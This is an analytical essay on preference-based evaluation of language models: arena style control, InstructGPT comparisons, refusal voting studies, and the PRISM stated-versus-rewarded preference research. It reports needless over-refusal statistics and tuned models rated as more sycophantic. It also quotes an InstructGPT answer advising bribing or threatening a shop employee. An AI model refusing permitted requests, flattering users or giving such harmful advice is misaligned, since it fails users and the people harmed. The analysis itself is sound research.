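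Style control for arenas grew out of an attempt to correct an LLM judge. AlpacaEval asks GPT-4 to compare a model's answers to 805 prompts with GPT-4's own. In a collection of its results from 258 models, the preferred answers averaged 325 words and the rejected ones 239. Length-controlled AlpacaEval adds a term for length to the calculation, and LMSYS gives its formula for the difference:

$$z = \tanh\left(\frac{f_i - f_j}{\text{SD}(f_i - f_j)}\right)$$

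The tanh function levels off. A length gap of one standard deviation counts as 0.76 and a gap of three as 0.995, so extra words beyond that barely change the adjustment. This seems sensible, because a reader hardly notices whether a rambling answer is four or five times too long. But the correction covers only length, so a model could still gain from bold text and emoji.

### Style as bias and style as quality

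Li and colleagues use two imaginary models to illustrate the case for adjusting for style. Model A is accurate but terse, while model B is less accurate but writes long, attractively formatted answers. If B wins, a developer could conclude that adding headings is the way to improve a model. Style control is meant to show how well A would do if presentation didn't influence voters.

The objection is that presentation is part of the answer. A recipe is easier to follow in separate steps, and phone contracts are easier to compare in a table than in paragraphs. Zilinskas and colleagues cite an analysis of 103 studies, with 12,201 participants, which found that cues such as headings and emphasis in learning materials helped people, on average, remember the material and apply it. Li and colleagues themselves accept part of this objection, noting that an answer that explains its reasoning will be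 longer and may also be better.

Adjusting for some features can make the problem worse. *MedArena* (2026), which collects votes from clinicians, counts citations as a style feature alongside length and formatting. If clinicians vote for answers with citations because they can use them to check details such as a recommended dose, the adjustment removes credit for making claims easy to verify.

Zilinskas and colleagues tested whether adjusting an arena's ranking for style brings it closer to rankings from tests of ability, as it should if style is only a source of bias. They compared the French ranking with Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, using models that appeared in both. The raw ranking had a rank correlation of 0.717 with the index. Adjusting for formatting lowered the correlation to 0.703, and adjusting for length and language as well lowered it to 0.635.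 The formatting adjustment also lowered the correlation with each of six other benchmarks, though chance could explain all of these differences.

On the live French leaderboard, style control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to 1st and Mistral Medium from 2nd to 28th. Many people would find the adjusted order more believable because of what they already thought of those models, but neither model was in the comparison with the index.

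The benchmark comparison doesn't prove that formatting counts as quality either, because physics and maths questions don't measure whether an explanation is easy to read. Zilinskas and colleagues sensibly recommend publishing both rankings. A model that ranks high on both is a safe choice. If a model falls 20 places after the adjustment, a buyer should read some of its answers to judge whether the formatting is useful or only decorative.

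### Whether style explains the tuned model's lead

Labelers' 85% preference for 175B InstructGPT over the 175B GPT-3 corresponds to a lead of 301 rating points. If one standard deviation more bold text adds 30 points, the two models would have to differ by ten standard deviations in bold text for it alone to explain the lead. In the French data, one standard deviation more of bold text, headers, lists and emoji together adds about 62 points. On these figures, style looks far too weak to explain the result.

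But style differences can add up when one model is consistently terse. In the first round of *RSI Arena*, NVIDIA's tuned version was 386 points ahead of the DeepSeek-tuned model before style control and 207 points ahead after it. Controlling for style therefore narrowed the gap between two models of the same size and pretraining by 179 points. Some of that reduction probably reflects content missing from the DeepSeek-tuned model's very short answers.

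Weights estimated from votes between assistants also can't simply be applied to a base model, because both answers in those votes usually attempt the task. When GPT-3 responded to a request for a story with three more story prompts, a voter had no reason to consider formatting. The effect of length already differs a great deal between short and long assistant answers, so there is little reason to expect it to hold for text that isn't an answer.

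Adding a base model to an arena wouldn't fully solve this. To separate style from a model's score, the formula relies on variation in length and formatting among that model's own answers. If a tuned model always opened by addressing the user and the base model never did, the votes between them couldn't show how much of the tuned model's lead came from the opening.

Arenas also don't measure the differences that matter most here, such as how a reply begins and whether it stops. Lin and colleagues called many of the tokens that tuning changes stylistic. Style defined that broadly might explain most of GPT-3's defeat, but it would include answering a question, which is a large part of being helpful. Base models often keep writing after they have answered, so length could even have helped GPT-3 if voters reward it. In that case, adjusting for length would increase InstructGPT's lead.

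Labelers also judged that InstructGPT attempted the right task more often and invented fewer facts on closed-domain tasks. These judgments are better evidence than the arena weights because they don't concern layout. Style could explain more of InstructGPT's lead over the model trained only by supervised fine-tuning than of its lead over the base model, because both fine-tuned models write in the form of an answer. In OpenAI's earlier work on summaries, length explained about a third of a similar gap.

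Researchers could test this directly with base-model outputs that answer the prompt. They would cut each output off where the answer ends, match its length and formatting to the tuned model's answer, and ask people to choose between the two. If the tuned model's win rate stayed near 85%, its advantage on those prompts would have to come from something other than rambling or formatting.

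## Whether preference tracks safety

Votes can favour the safer answer only if judges value safety and can see the danger in the text. Their instructions partly determine what they value, and labelers in the InstructGPT study received different instructions at different stages.

### InstructGPT's rule for harmful answers

Ouyang and colleagues used a broad definition of harm that covered physical, psychological and social harm to people, as well as damage to property, the environment and important institutions. They told labelers to treat bad real-world advice and the promotion of illegal activity as harmful.

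Labelers put helpfulness first when they produced training data. The researchers say any other order would have required difficult design decisions, which they left for later. In the final evaluations, labelers put truthfulness and harmlessness first because these were what the researchers really cared about.

The evaluation rule had an exception for answers that were much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, but the exception didn't cover high-stakes areas such as loan applications, therapy, or medical or legal advice. If two answers were about equally helpful but harmful in different ways, labelers gave the lower rank to the one more likely to hurt the people most affected by the task. If they couldn't tell which one that was, they marked a tie.

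One of the published samples shows how much the order of priorities matters. Given a prompt about how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, GPT-3 continued with more questions, including how to get away with murder. InstructGPT gave advice, including bribing or threatening an employee. In training, a labeler should have preferred InstructGPT's answer because it does what the user asked. In the final evaluation, the same labeler should probably have preferred GPT-3's useless list, because InstructGPT's answer is also much more harmful and the exception for much more helpful answers therefore doesn't apply.

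InstructGPT still won 85% of its comparisons with GPT-3 at the same size when raters were told to put harmlessness first. This is possible because few ordinary prompts involve a conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness. If 2% of the prompts had been dangerous requests and InstructGPT had lost on all of them, it could have reached 85% by winning on 87% of the rest.

Answers that gave harmful advice or encouraged violence were too rare on customers' prompts for the labelers' yes/no labels to show a difference between the models. The overall win rate is therefore very weak evidence about which models are safer.

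### Toxicity and bias

To get enough cases, the researchers needed prompts that were likely to produce toxic text. They took 5,000 sentence openings from the RealToxicityPrompts collection, spread evenly from innocuous to very toxic, and had the models continue them. An automatic scorer, the Perspective API, rated how toxic each continuation was. The table gives the average scores for the 175B models, where a higher score means more toxic text.

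| Instruction before the opening | GPT-3 | SFT model | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.231 | 0.211 | 0.234 |
| Be polite, respectful and unbiased | 0.233 | 0.199 | 0.196 |
| Be as biased and offensive as possible | 0.285 | 0.256 | 0.400 |

Ouyang and colleagues report that InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when asked to be respectful. The average toxicity score in their table is only 16% lower, perhaps because the 25% figure counts toxic outputs instead of averaging scores. Without the request for respect, InstructGPT had no advantage. When asked to be offensive, it was much more toxic than GPT-3.

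InstructGPT's skill at following instructions can explain all three results. When the models were asked to be respectful, InstructGPT's toxicity score fell, while GPT-3's barely changed. Tuning made toxicity easier to control, which helps both a company that wants a polite assistant and someone who wants abusive text.

Labelers also judged the continuations of 1,729 openings. They rated each one for toxicity and for how plausibly it continued the sentence, then ranked the continuations. They too found InstructGPT less toxic than GPT-3 only when the prompt asked for respectful output. The SFT model's continuations were the least toxic, but they were also the least plausible, and labelers ranked them last. The researchers suggest that the model may have written very short or degenerate text, which would probably not offend anyone but would not be very useful.

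The instructions for this task probably contributed to the result. Labelers were supposed to prioritize toxicity over plausibility only when all the continuations were plausible, so the SFT model's last place doesn't show that they were indifferent to toxicity. Still, a developer who kept only the ranking would have unknowingly discarded the least toxic model.

The bias tests didn't involve votes. The researchers gave the models pairs of sentences that differed in one detail, such as whether a mechanic was "he" or "she", and compared the probabilities of the two versions. They summarised each pair by its entropy:

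$$H = -\sum_i P_i \log_2 P_i$$

$P_i$ is the probability of version $i$, scaled so that the two add up to 1. An even split gives 1 bit, and putting all the probability on one version gives 0. On CrowS-Pairs, a set of 1,508 such items about several kinds of stereotype, the 175B GPT-3 averaged 0.410 bits and InstructGPT 0.413, so tuning made almost no difference. With the request for respect, GPT-3 averaged 0.362 and InstructGPT 0.243. For a single pair, a split of about 92 to 8 gives 0.41 bits, and a split of about 96 to 4 gives 0.24.

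By this measure, InstructGPT became more biased when asked to be respectful. But entropy measures only how uneven the probabilities are, so a model that always chose the version that goes against the stereotype would score as just as biased as one that always chose the stereotype. Ouyang and colleagues found no clear pattern in the bias and think the instructed models may have been more certain of their outputs, stereotyped or not.

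### Judging helpfulness and harmlessness separately

If judges give one overall verdict, somebody has to decide in advance how much harm a helpful answer may do. Researchers can postpone that decision by collecting separate votes on helpfulness and harm, as Bai, Jones and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic did in *Training a helpful and harmless assistant with reinforcement learning from human feedback* (2022). In one set of conversations, crowd workers asked a model for help and chose the more helpful of two replies. In the other, they tried to provoke harmful behaviour and chose the more harmful reply, so that the researchers could train the model against it.

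A reward model trained on only one of these sets did worse than chance at predicting votes in the other. This makes sense if a refusal is usually the worst reply to someone who wants help and the best reply to someone trying to cause harm. A reward model trained on both sets predicted both kinds of vote fairly well, which it could do by taking the request into account.

Another approach is to tell the judge what the right behaviour is. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) includes such a rubric for LLM judges comparing two replies to a dangerous request. The rubric is based on the premise that the model should refuse, so it favours a clear, brief and polite refusal and penalises usable harmful instructions. With this rubric, InstructGPT's advice to the shoplifter should lose to almost any refusal. But we can't tell from the verdict whether refusing was right, because whoever sorted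 the requests into "dangerous" and "harmless" had already decided that.

### How users vote on refusals

Users of a public arena have no such rubric. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analysed 49,938 votes from Chatbot Arena on conversations with a single prompt. He labelled 3,500 replies by hand and used them to train a classifier, which then sorted the rest. The classifier was 88% accurate in a test, so some replies are in the wrong category.

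Pasch separates ethical refusals, where the model declines because a request is unsafe or inappropriate, from technical refusals, where it declines because it can't do the task. Pasch classifies a reply that includes a concern but still attempts the task as a disclaimer.

| Type of reply | Won | Lost | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal answer | 36% | 33% | 31% |
| Answer with an ethical disclaimer | 38% | 34% | 28% |
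| Technical refusal | 16% | 46% | 39% |
| Ethical refusal | 8% | 51% | 41% |

When voters compared refusals with normal answers, ethical refusals won only 4% of the time and technical refusals 13%. Answers with an ethical disclaimer did much better against normal answers, winning 27% of the time. Their overall win rate was higher, at 38%, probably partly because the other model sometimes refused.

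Ethical refusals won only about 14% of votes when ties are excluded, and only 28.5% when each tie counts as half a win. They still did worse than technical refusals after Pasch adjusted for the models involved and the length of the replies.

These voters wrote the prompts themselves. If someone asks for help with a scam and the model refuses, that same person judges the refusal, with no input from the intended victim. A paid labeler has less personal stake in getting the answer and may also have instructions to put harmlessness first, so labelers and users could easily disagree about the same refusal.

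Pasch (2025), in *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, found that LLM judges rated ethical refusals significantly better than users did, but found no such difference for technical refusals. A developer who relied on an LLM judge could therefore underestimate how much ethical refusals annoy users. The judge's ratings might also match a safety policy more closely than users' ratings do.

### Justified and needless refusals

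A refusal is justified if answering would create a serious enough risk, and needless if the request only resembles a dangerous one. Someone who asks which cleaning products they must never mix probably wants to avoid making a toxic gas, so refusing to answer would make an accident more likely. A refusal is justified if someone asks how to fill a neighbour's flat with the gas, because it protects the neighbour.

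Pasch used OpenAI's moderation tool as a rough way to separate the two. It flagged 796 of the 2,655 prompts that had led to an ethical refusal. The other 70% included light-hearted jokes and questions about cheating in video games. Refusals won 11% of votes on flagged prompts and 7% on unflagged ones. Excluding ties, those shares were about a fifth and a ninth.

Voters were thus somewhat more accepting of refusals that had a better reason, but refusals usually lost in both groups. The tool's flags are an imperfect guide to which refusals were justified. For instance, it flags violent content, which may be acceptable in a novel.

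Suppose two models are equally good, except that one refuses the 1% of requests that are truly dangerous and loses each of those votes. Its win rate is 49.5%, which puts it about 3 rating points behind. If it also needlessly refuses another 3% of requests, its win rate falls to 48% and the gap grows to about 14 points. Most of the penalty comes from needless refusals, so the rating gives developers a good reason to remove them. But each justified refusal lowers the rating just as much as a needless one, so developers can't tell from the rating alone which kind to cut.

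In Pasch's data, longer ethical refusals also won more often, by 9 percentage points per standard deviation of length, perhaps because they gave reasons or suggested alternatives. The rubric for LLM judges favours brevity and penalises long refusals that repeat risky content, so a refusal written to please voters could score worse with an LLM judge.

In *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), Zheng, Hu and colleagues had 480 people evaluate 3,840 pairs of requests and replies. Replies that partially complied, giving general information without details that someone could act on, cut negative reactions by more than half compared with flat refusals. The type of reply accounted for about 22% of the variation in how ethically appropriate people found the replies, compared with 0.04% for whether the user's motive was benign or harmful.

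If people barely consider a user's motive, their approval is a poor way to tell a justified refusal from a needless one. Partial compliance may still be a sensible policy, but its popularity isn't evidence that it is safe. Its safety depends on whether the response leaves out the details a malicious user would need, and someone with no knowledge of the subject can't judge that.

Technical refusals can also protect users, for example when the alternative is to invent a drug dose. In an experiment reported in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), people liked genuine answers best but were more satisfied with invented answers than with refusals. When refusals were infrequent, adding an explanation raised average satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91, but a model tuned only for satisfaction would still learn to invent answers.

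### What users do after a refusal

People can also show their displeasure by leaving. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used conversation logs from 15 models to measure whether users sent another message after a refusal. People who make risky requests may be more likely to leave anyway, which would bias a simple comparison of refused and answered requests. Kireyev therefore compared what users did after a model refused a prompt with what they did after the same model answered an almost identical one. A model can do both because it chooses tokens partly at random.

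Adjusting for the prompts can change the result substantially. For one model, Koala-13b, users seemed 21 percentage points less likely to continue after a refusal, but only about 3 points less likely after Kireyev's adjustment. This problem affects Pasch's votes less because both replies in a comparison answer the same prompt.

Thirteen combinations of model and data source had enough data for a precise estimate. In seven, a refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to continue. The other six showed no clear effect. For GPT-4, the drop shrank from 17.4 points in the March 2023 version to 9.8 points in the January 2024 version.

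Llama 13B, the only base model in the group, showed no effect, with an estimate of +0.3 points. Kireyev considers this consistent with the idea that users' aversion to refusals arises with safety-tuned models. Alternatively, the base model's other replies may often have been so unhelpful that a refusal was no worse.

Whether a user continues a conversation is a poor measure of satisfaction and a worse measure of safety. In one set of GPT-3.5 conversations, users appeared more likely to continue after a refusal, although the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no effect. Kireyev found that 78% of the non-empty messages these users sent after a refusal repeated or escalated the refused request. A user who asks how to hurt someone and gives up after a refusal counts as a loss in these figures, though the refusal may have been meant to make the user give up.

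The effect of a refusal also depends on who is using the model. A refusal from GPT-4o reduced the chance that the user sent another message by 7.6 percentage points in general traffic and by 2.9 points in a sample chosen to contain more risky prompts. Both data sources attract enthusiasts and people testing the models, so these figures may not hold for an ordinary consumer product.

*User preferences for large language model refusals* (Kireyev and Vitorino, 2025) uses Arena votes to model how refusals can influence which model people choose and whether they make risky requests at all. If refusals have these effects, a company with a strict policy may lose some customers and receive fewer dangerous requests from those who stay.

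### Harm that a vote can't register

Suppose two models each write a fake email from a bank. The person who asked for it votes for the more convincing one, but the people who will lose money to it don't vote. A labeler who sees only the prompt may think the email is for staff training. Ouyang and colleagues faced this problem with toxic text, which is harmful in a chatbot but could be useful for training a program to detect abuse.

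Rare failures are hard to find with votes, however careful the judges are. If a model fails with probability $p$ on each prompt, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ prompts is $(1-p)^n$, which falls to 5% when $p$ is about $3/n$. The main InstructGPT test had 3,196 prompts, so even if labelers had found no dangerous answers, a rate of roughly one in 1,000 would have remained possible. At that rate, a model giving a million answers a day would give about 1,000 dangerous ones. A single dangerous answer that lost its comparison would have changed the test's win rate by only 0.03 percentage points.

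Other harms appear only after users have stated their preference. A user may be pleased with code that has a security flaw and learn about the flaw only when someone exploits it months later. Users can also like sycophantic advice that later damages a relationship.

Because difficult cases are rare, safety testers seek them out instead of waiting for them. In red teaming, people or programs try to provoke harmful output. Kireyev cites several standard collections of prompts for this, including HarmBench and JailbreakBench. Testers usually report the share of attempts that succeed, which doesn't depend on whether users liked the answers.

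A test also has to count needless refusals, or a model could get a perfect score by refusing everything. XSTest and OR-Bench, which Kireyev also cites, are designed to detect models that refuse too much. Needless refusals and answers to dangerous requests need separate figures. On a test with 50 dangerous requests and 50 harmless ones, a model that refused only the dangerous requests and a model that refused only the harmless ones would both have a refusal rate of 50%.

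These tests can still miss attacks that nobody has thought of, and a developer can train a model to pass them. They usually cover only the model's output, not what people do with it. Researchers would need follow-up studies or incident reports to learn whether anyone sent the bank email or exploited the flawed code.

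## What people say they want and what they reward

Someone who votes against refusals in an arena might still say they want a safe assistant. To find out how well such statements match people's ratings, researchers have to collect both from the same people. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) contains both for 1,500 crowdworkers born in 75 countries.

Participants first rated their agreement with statements such as "It is important that an AI language model produces factual and informative responses" on sliders from 0 to 100. Helpfulness and factuality averaged highest, at about 90 and 89. Safety averaged 81, with more disagreement, and reflecting the participant's own values averaged only 54.

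Most participants then held about six conversations. They chose the subjects, though for some conversations the researchers asked them to pick a topic that mattered to them or one that people around them disagreed about. In each conversation, up to four of 21 models answered the opening prompt, and participants rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". Afterwards, they rated the answer they liked best on the same attributes as in the survey and said how much each attribute had influenced their choice.

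These participants wrote their own prompts, which makes them more like users than InstructGPT's labelers were. But they were paid, and may not have needed the answers.

Economists call the preferences they infer from people's choices "revealed preferences". Kirk and colleagues avoid this term for their ratings because the inference requires assumptions about how people choose. They found only weak correlations between the survey answers and the reasons people later gave for their choices.

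### What the ratings rewarded

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, reanalysed 29,347 of these ratings from 1,396 participants. They wrote a program to measure twelve features of each answer's text. Seven were meant to match the attributes in the survey, and the survey hadn't asked about the other five, which included length. They then compared answers to the same prompt, adjusting for which model wrote each answer and where it appeared on the screen. The table shows the change in rating points associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in a feature.

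| Feature | Attribute in the survey | Rating points |
|---|---|---|
| Length | – | +5.56 |
| Similarity to the prompt | Helpfulness | +3.69 |
| Refusals and "as an AI" disclaimers | – | −2.14 |
| Lists and headings | – | +1.93 |
| Coherence | Good writing | +1.58 |
| Words of caution | Safety | +0.05 |

The seven survey-based measures and the five other features explained similar shares of the variation in ratings. Model and position effects alone explained 19.5%. Adding the survey-based measures raised this to 22.6%, and adding the other five features instead raised it to 23.1%. Even with both groups included, about three-quarters of the variation remained unexplained.

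Next, Chen and colleagues tested whether people who said an attribute mattered more to them also rewarded it more:

$$s_{icj} = \alpha_c + \sum_k (\beta_k + \gamma_k S_{ik})\,x_{cjk} + \mu_{m(j)} + \pi_{p(j)} + \varepsilon_{icj}$$

Here $s_{icj}$ is person $i$'s rating of answer $j$ in conversation $c$, and $x_{cjk}$ is the amount of feature $k$ in that answer. $\alpha_c$ accounts for anything the answers in a conversation share, such as a difficult prompt or a generous rater. $\mu$ and $\pi$ adjust for the model and the answer's position, and $\varepsilon$ is the unexplained remainder. $S_{ik}$ is how important the person said the matching attribute was, relative to their other priorities. If people who put factuality first also reward it more, the $\gamma_k$ for factuality will be positive.

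Across the seven attributes, $\gamma_k$ averaged 0.09 rating points, with a 95% interval from −0.08 to 0.25. By this test, people's stated priorities barely predicted what they rewarded.

The text measures were crude, however. The factuality measure counted numbers and capitalised words, so an answer full of wrong dates would score well. Chen and colleagues therefore also described each model by how other participants had perceived its answers. They built these profiles from a random half of the participants and tested them on the other half.

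With the profiles, the average $\gamma_k$ rose to 0.93. For example, people who said safety was relatively important tended to give relatively high ratings to models that other people had found safe. The link was strongest for helpfulness and good writing, and weakest for reflecting the participant's values.

The profiles record what other participants perceived, so this doesn't show that people who value factuality reward accurate answers. Participants also perceived longer answers as more factual, and length was more strongly associated with perceived factuality than numbers and capitalised words were. If long answers seem factual whether or not they are, people who say they want factuality can choose the answers that seem most factual and still reward mistakes.

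### Why priorities and ratings might not match

The reanalysis considers four explanations for the weak link between stated priorities and the text measures. One is that people may not know what affects their judgments, and may explain a choice by what they think ought to have mattered. But if this were the whole explanation, changing how each attribute was measured shouldn't have helped as much as it did.

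People may still know what quality they were looking for without knowing what made an answer seem to have it. Participants' reasons for choosing an answer were closely related to how they rated it on the same attribute, but only weakly to its measured features. Someone might sincerely say they chose an answer because it was informative, unaware that its length made it seem so. Participants gave their reasons and ratings together, after the conversation, so some of the agreement may come from wanting to sound consistent.

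Poor measures of the attributes are a more convincing explanation, because most of the text measures barely tracked participants' own perceptions. Chen and colleagues also weighted all twelve features by how well they predicted those perceptions. The results fell between those for the simple text measures and those for the profiles, but both differences were too uncertain to establish a steady improvement.

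The profiles may also have done better because they average many people's judgments, which reduces noise. The match could also reflect general quality, since a model that people like tends to score well on everything. To test for general quality, the researchers paired each priority with the profile for a different attribute, such as safety with creativity. The average $\gamma_k$ fell to −0.06, so general quality can't explain the whole result, though averaging could still explain part of it.

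Finally, what people want can change with the request. In conversations about controversial topics, length raised scores by 1.68 points more than in other conversations, and refusals lowered scores less. Someone may want a full account of an abortion debate but a one-line answer about a train ticket, and a single slider can't record both preferences.

The study can't fully separate these explanations because it is observational, and the researchers added the comparison between kinds of measure after writing their analysis plan. The models also date from late 2023 and had instructions to keep answers to 50 words or fewer. The median answer was 57 words, so a longer answer was often only a paragraph. The large weight on length may not hold for today's much longer answers.

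### Asking for shorter answers

Participants could also comment on each conversation, and some asked for shorter or longer answers. These requests predicted the weight people gave to length better than their relative priorities on the sliders did. By the study's estimate, someone who asked for shorter answers in half of their other conversations, and never for longer ones, would give length about 3 points less weight than someone who made no such requests, enough to more than halve the average weight of 5.56.

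The link also held when the researchers used only requests from earlier conversations, so people weren't just describing ratings they had already given. The program that detected the requests found only about a fifth of them, but when it flagged one, it was right about three-quarters of the time.

A developer who wants to know how long answers should be would therefore do better to ask people about length than about how much they value helpfulness. Many preference surveys cover only broad qualities.

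### Differences between people

Participants in PRISM did not all prefer the same model. Kirk and colleagues estimated that even the most popular model among US participants would be a person's first choice only 45% of the time when shown with three others chosen at random.

People also differed consistently in how much weight they gave to particular features, especially length. After adjusting for how widely each person spread their ratings, the average weight on length was 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.17 between people. If the weights are normally distributed, about 9% of people prefer shorter answers, other things being equal.

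Identifying those people is much harder. Chen and colleagues randomly split each person's conversations in half and estimated the person's weights from each half. The two sets of estimates were almost uncorrelated. Their simulations showed that, with about six conversations per person, this result is expected even if people's weights really differ.

Personal information did little to help predict which of two answers someone would rate higher. A simple model that treated everyone alike was right 65.8% of the time. Adding the most useful personal information, including people's written feedback, raised this by 0.13 percentage points, while switching to a better statistical model without personal information raised it by 1.11 points.

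In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested personalisation by tuning models and asking people to use them. In September 2025, almost two years after the original PRISM study, they brought back 530 of its participants. Each person talked to four versions of Llama without knowing which was which. One was Meta's standard instruction-tuned 8B model. The researchers had tuned another on everyone's PRISM ratings, and a third on the same ratings with a short learned code for each person. The fourth had a description of the person in its prompt.

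Participants chose the personally tuned model's first answer 31.8% of the time, the jointly tuned model's 28.5%, the standard model's 22.0% and the prompted model's 17.7%. After full conversations, they rated the jointly tuned model 4.3 points above the standard one and the personally tuned model 5.8 points above it. About three-quarters of the personally tuned model's improvement over the standard one came from training on everybody's ratings together.

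Both tuned models wrote longer answers, which explains part of their lead, but the personally tuned model stayed ahead even when length was adjusted for. An LLM that graded the conversations also scored the tuned models as more sycophantic, and participants rated more sycophantic conversations higher.

The two studies offer different explanations for the small gain from personalisation. *PRISM-X* proposes that people may share enough preferences for joint training to suit most of them. The reanalysis suggests that people do differ, but that a few conversations aren't enough to learn how. Collecting many more ratings from each person would help settle this.

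### Whether people repeat their judgments

*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) criticises current tuning methods for treating preferences as uniform and static. But what PRISM's participants said they wanted changed little over two years. In 2023 they wrote a few sentences about how an AI should behave. When the *PRISM-X* researchers showed them these sentences again, 92% agreed that the sentences still reflected their preferences. The 92% figure probably overstates how stable the preferences were, because it is easier to agree with your own old statement than to write the same one again, and 47% changed their statements when given the chance.

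Their judgments of particular conversations were less consistent. In *PRISM-X*, people rated and ranked the same four conversations, but their highest-rated conversation was also their top-ranked one only 68.8% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Some of the mismatches may have been near-ties. When Kirk, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o read the conversations and predict each person's ranking, it identified the person's favourite only 40.1% of the time, though it predicted the models' overall popularity almost exactly.

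Psychologists have known for decades that people may choose one option in a direct comparison but rate the other higher. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, apply this research to the data used to train language models. They argue that some answers in preference studies reflect no preference, because people asked for an opinion tend to give one even if they don't have one. In other cases, people form a preference on the spot from whatever they happen to notice, and might choose differently on another day.

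Removing the least consistent people from PluriHarms, a collection of judgments about harm, changed the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13 points on a 100-point scale. Dropping people at random would also flip some close majorities, but the shift in average ratings suggests that the inconsistent people leaned in a particular direction.

Ghafouri and colleagues accept that training on such data can be defensible. Someone who chooses answer A in 75% of contexts may have a real but weak preference for it. They also think people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better, as was presumably the case for many of InstructGPT's wins over GPT-3.

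But consistent answers aren't enough to show that a study measured what it was meant to. If one rater always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" and another always takes it to mean "emotionally supportive", both will answer consistently. Averaging their votes would mix answers to two different questions.

### Whether a choice shows what someone values

Suppose a student preparing for an exam asks for help with a maths problem and gets two answers, one with the full solution and one with a hint. She chooses the solution and would choose it again tomorrow. Her preference is stable, but we can't infer from it whether she cares about learning the method or whether the solution will help her pass.

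In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that preferences can't adequately represent human values, because a preference ranks one option above another without including the reason. In their view, people construct preferences by judging the options against several values, such as honesty or health, and weighing those values against each other.

Sometimes people can't weigh competing values against each other. For example, someone choosing between staying in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty and moving to one with material security but no political freedom might rank neither option above the other without thinking them equally good. A reward model can't represent this, because it gives each option a number, which means any two options are either tied or ranked.

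Leaving out the reasons also makes it harder to predict what someone will want in a new situation. The student may want hints at the start of term but full solutions the night before the exam. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems should instead follow standards suited to their role, negotiated by the people they affect. For a tutor, one such standard might be to offer a hint first.

Others have tried to correct preferences instead, for instance by ignoring choices driven by addiction. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) objects that every such correction depends on a value judgment from outside the preferences. Somebody has to decide, for example, that addiction disqualifies a choice but impatience doesn't. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that people form preferences partly through using AI. If a year of getting full solutions left the student unwilling to attempt a problem herself,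 her votes would still make her look satisfied.

There is still a good case for using preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept them for narrow tasks, such as maths homework, in which people can easily weigh what matters. The student's case shows that even homework can raise wider questions, but if both answers had given full solutions and she had noticed a mistake in one, her choice would have been a sensible guide. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also point out that labelers usually judge something limited, such as how well an answer follows instructions, rather than what is good for the user's life as a whole.

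Overriding a preference also means that somebody else decides what is good for the user. The student may know that she already understands the method and is short of time, but a tutor's standard doesn't account for that. People would also have to agree on the standard, so developers would still need to ask them what they want, but they would be asking about a general rule instead of two answers.

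An assistant could ask the student at the start of term whether she wants hints or solutions. Her answer would also be a preference, but she would be thinking about the exam instead of the problem in front of her. If she asked for hints and then kept voting for solutions, a developer couldn't work out from the votes alone which preference to follow.
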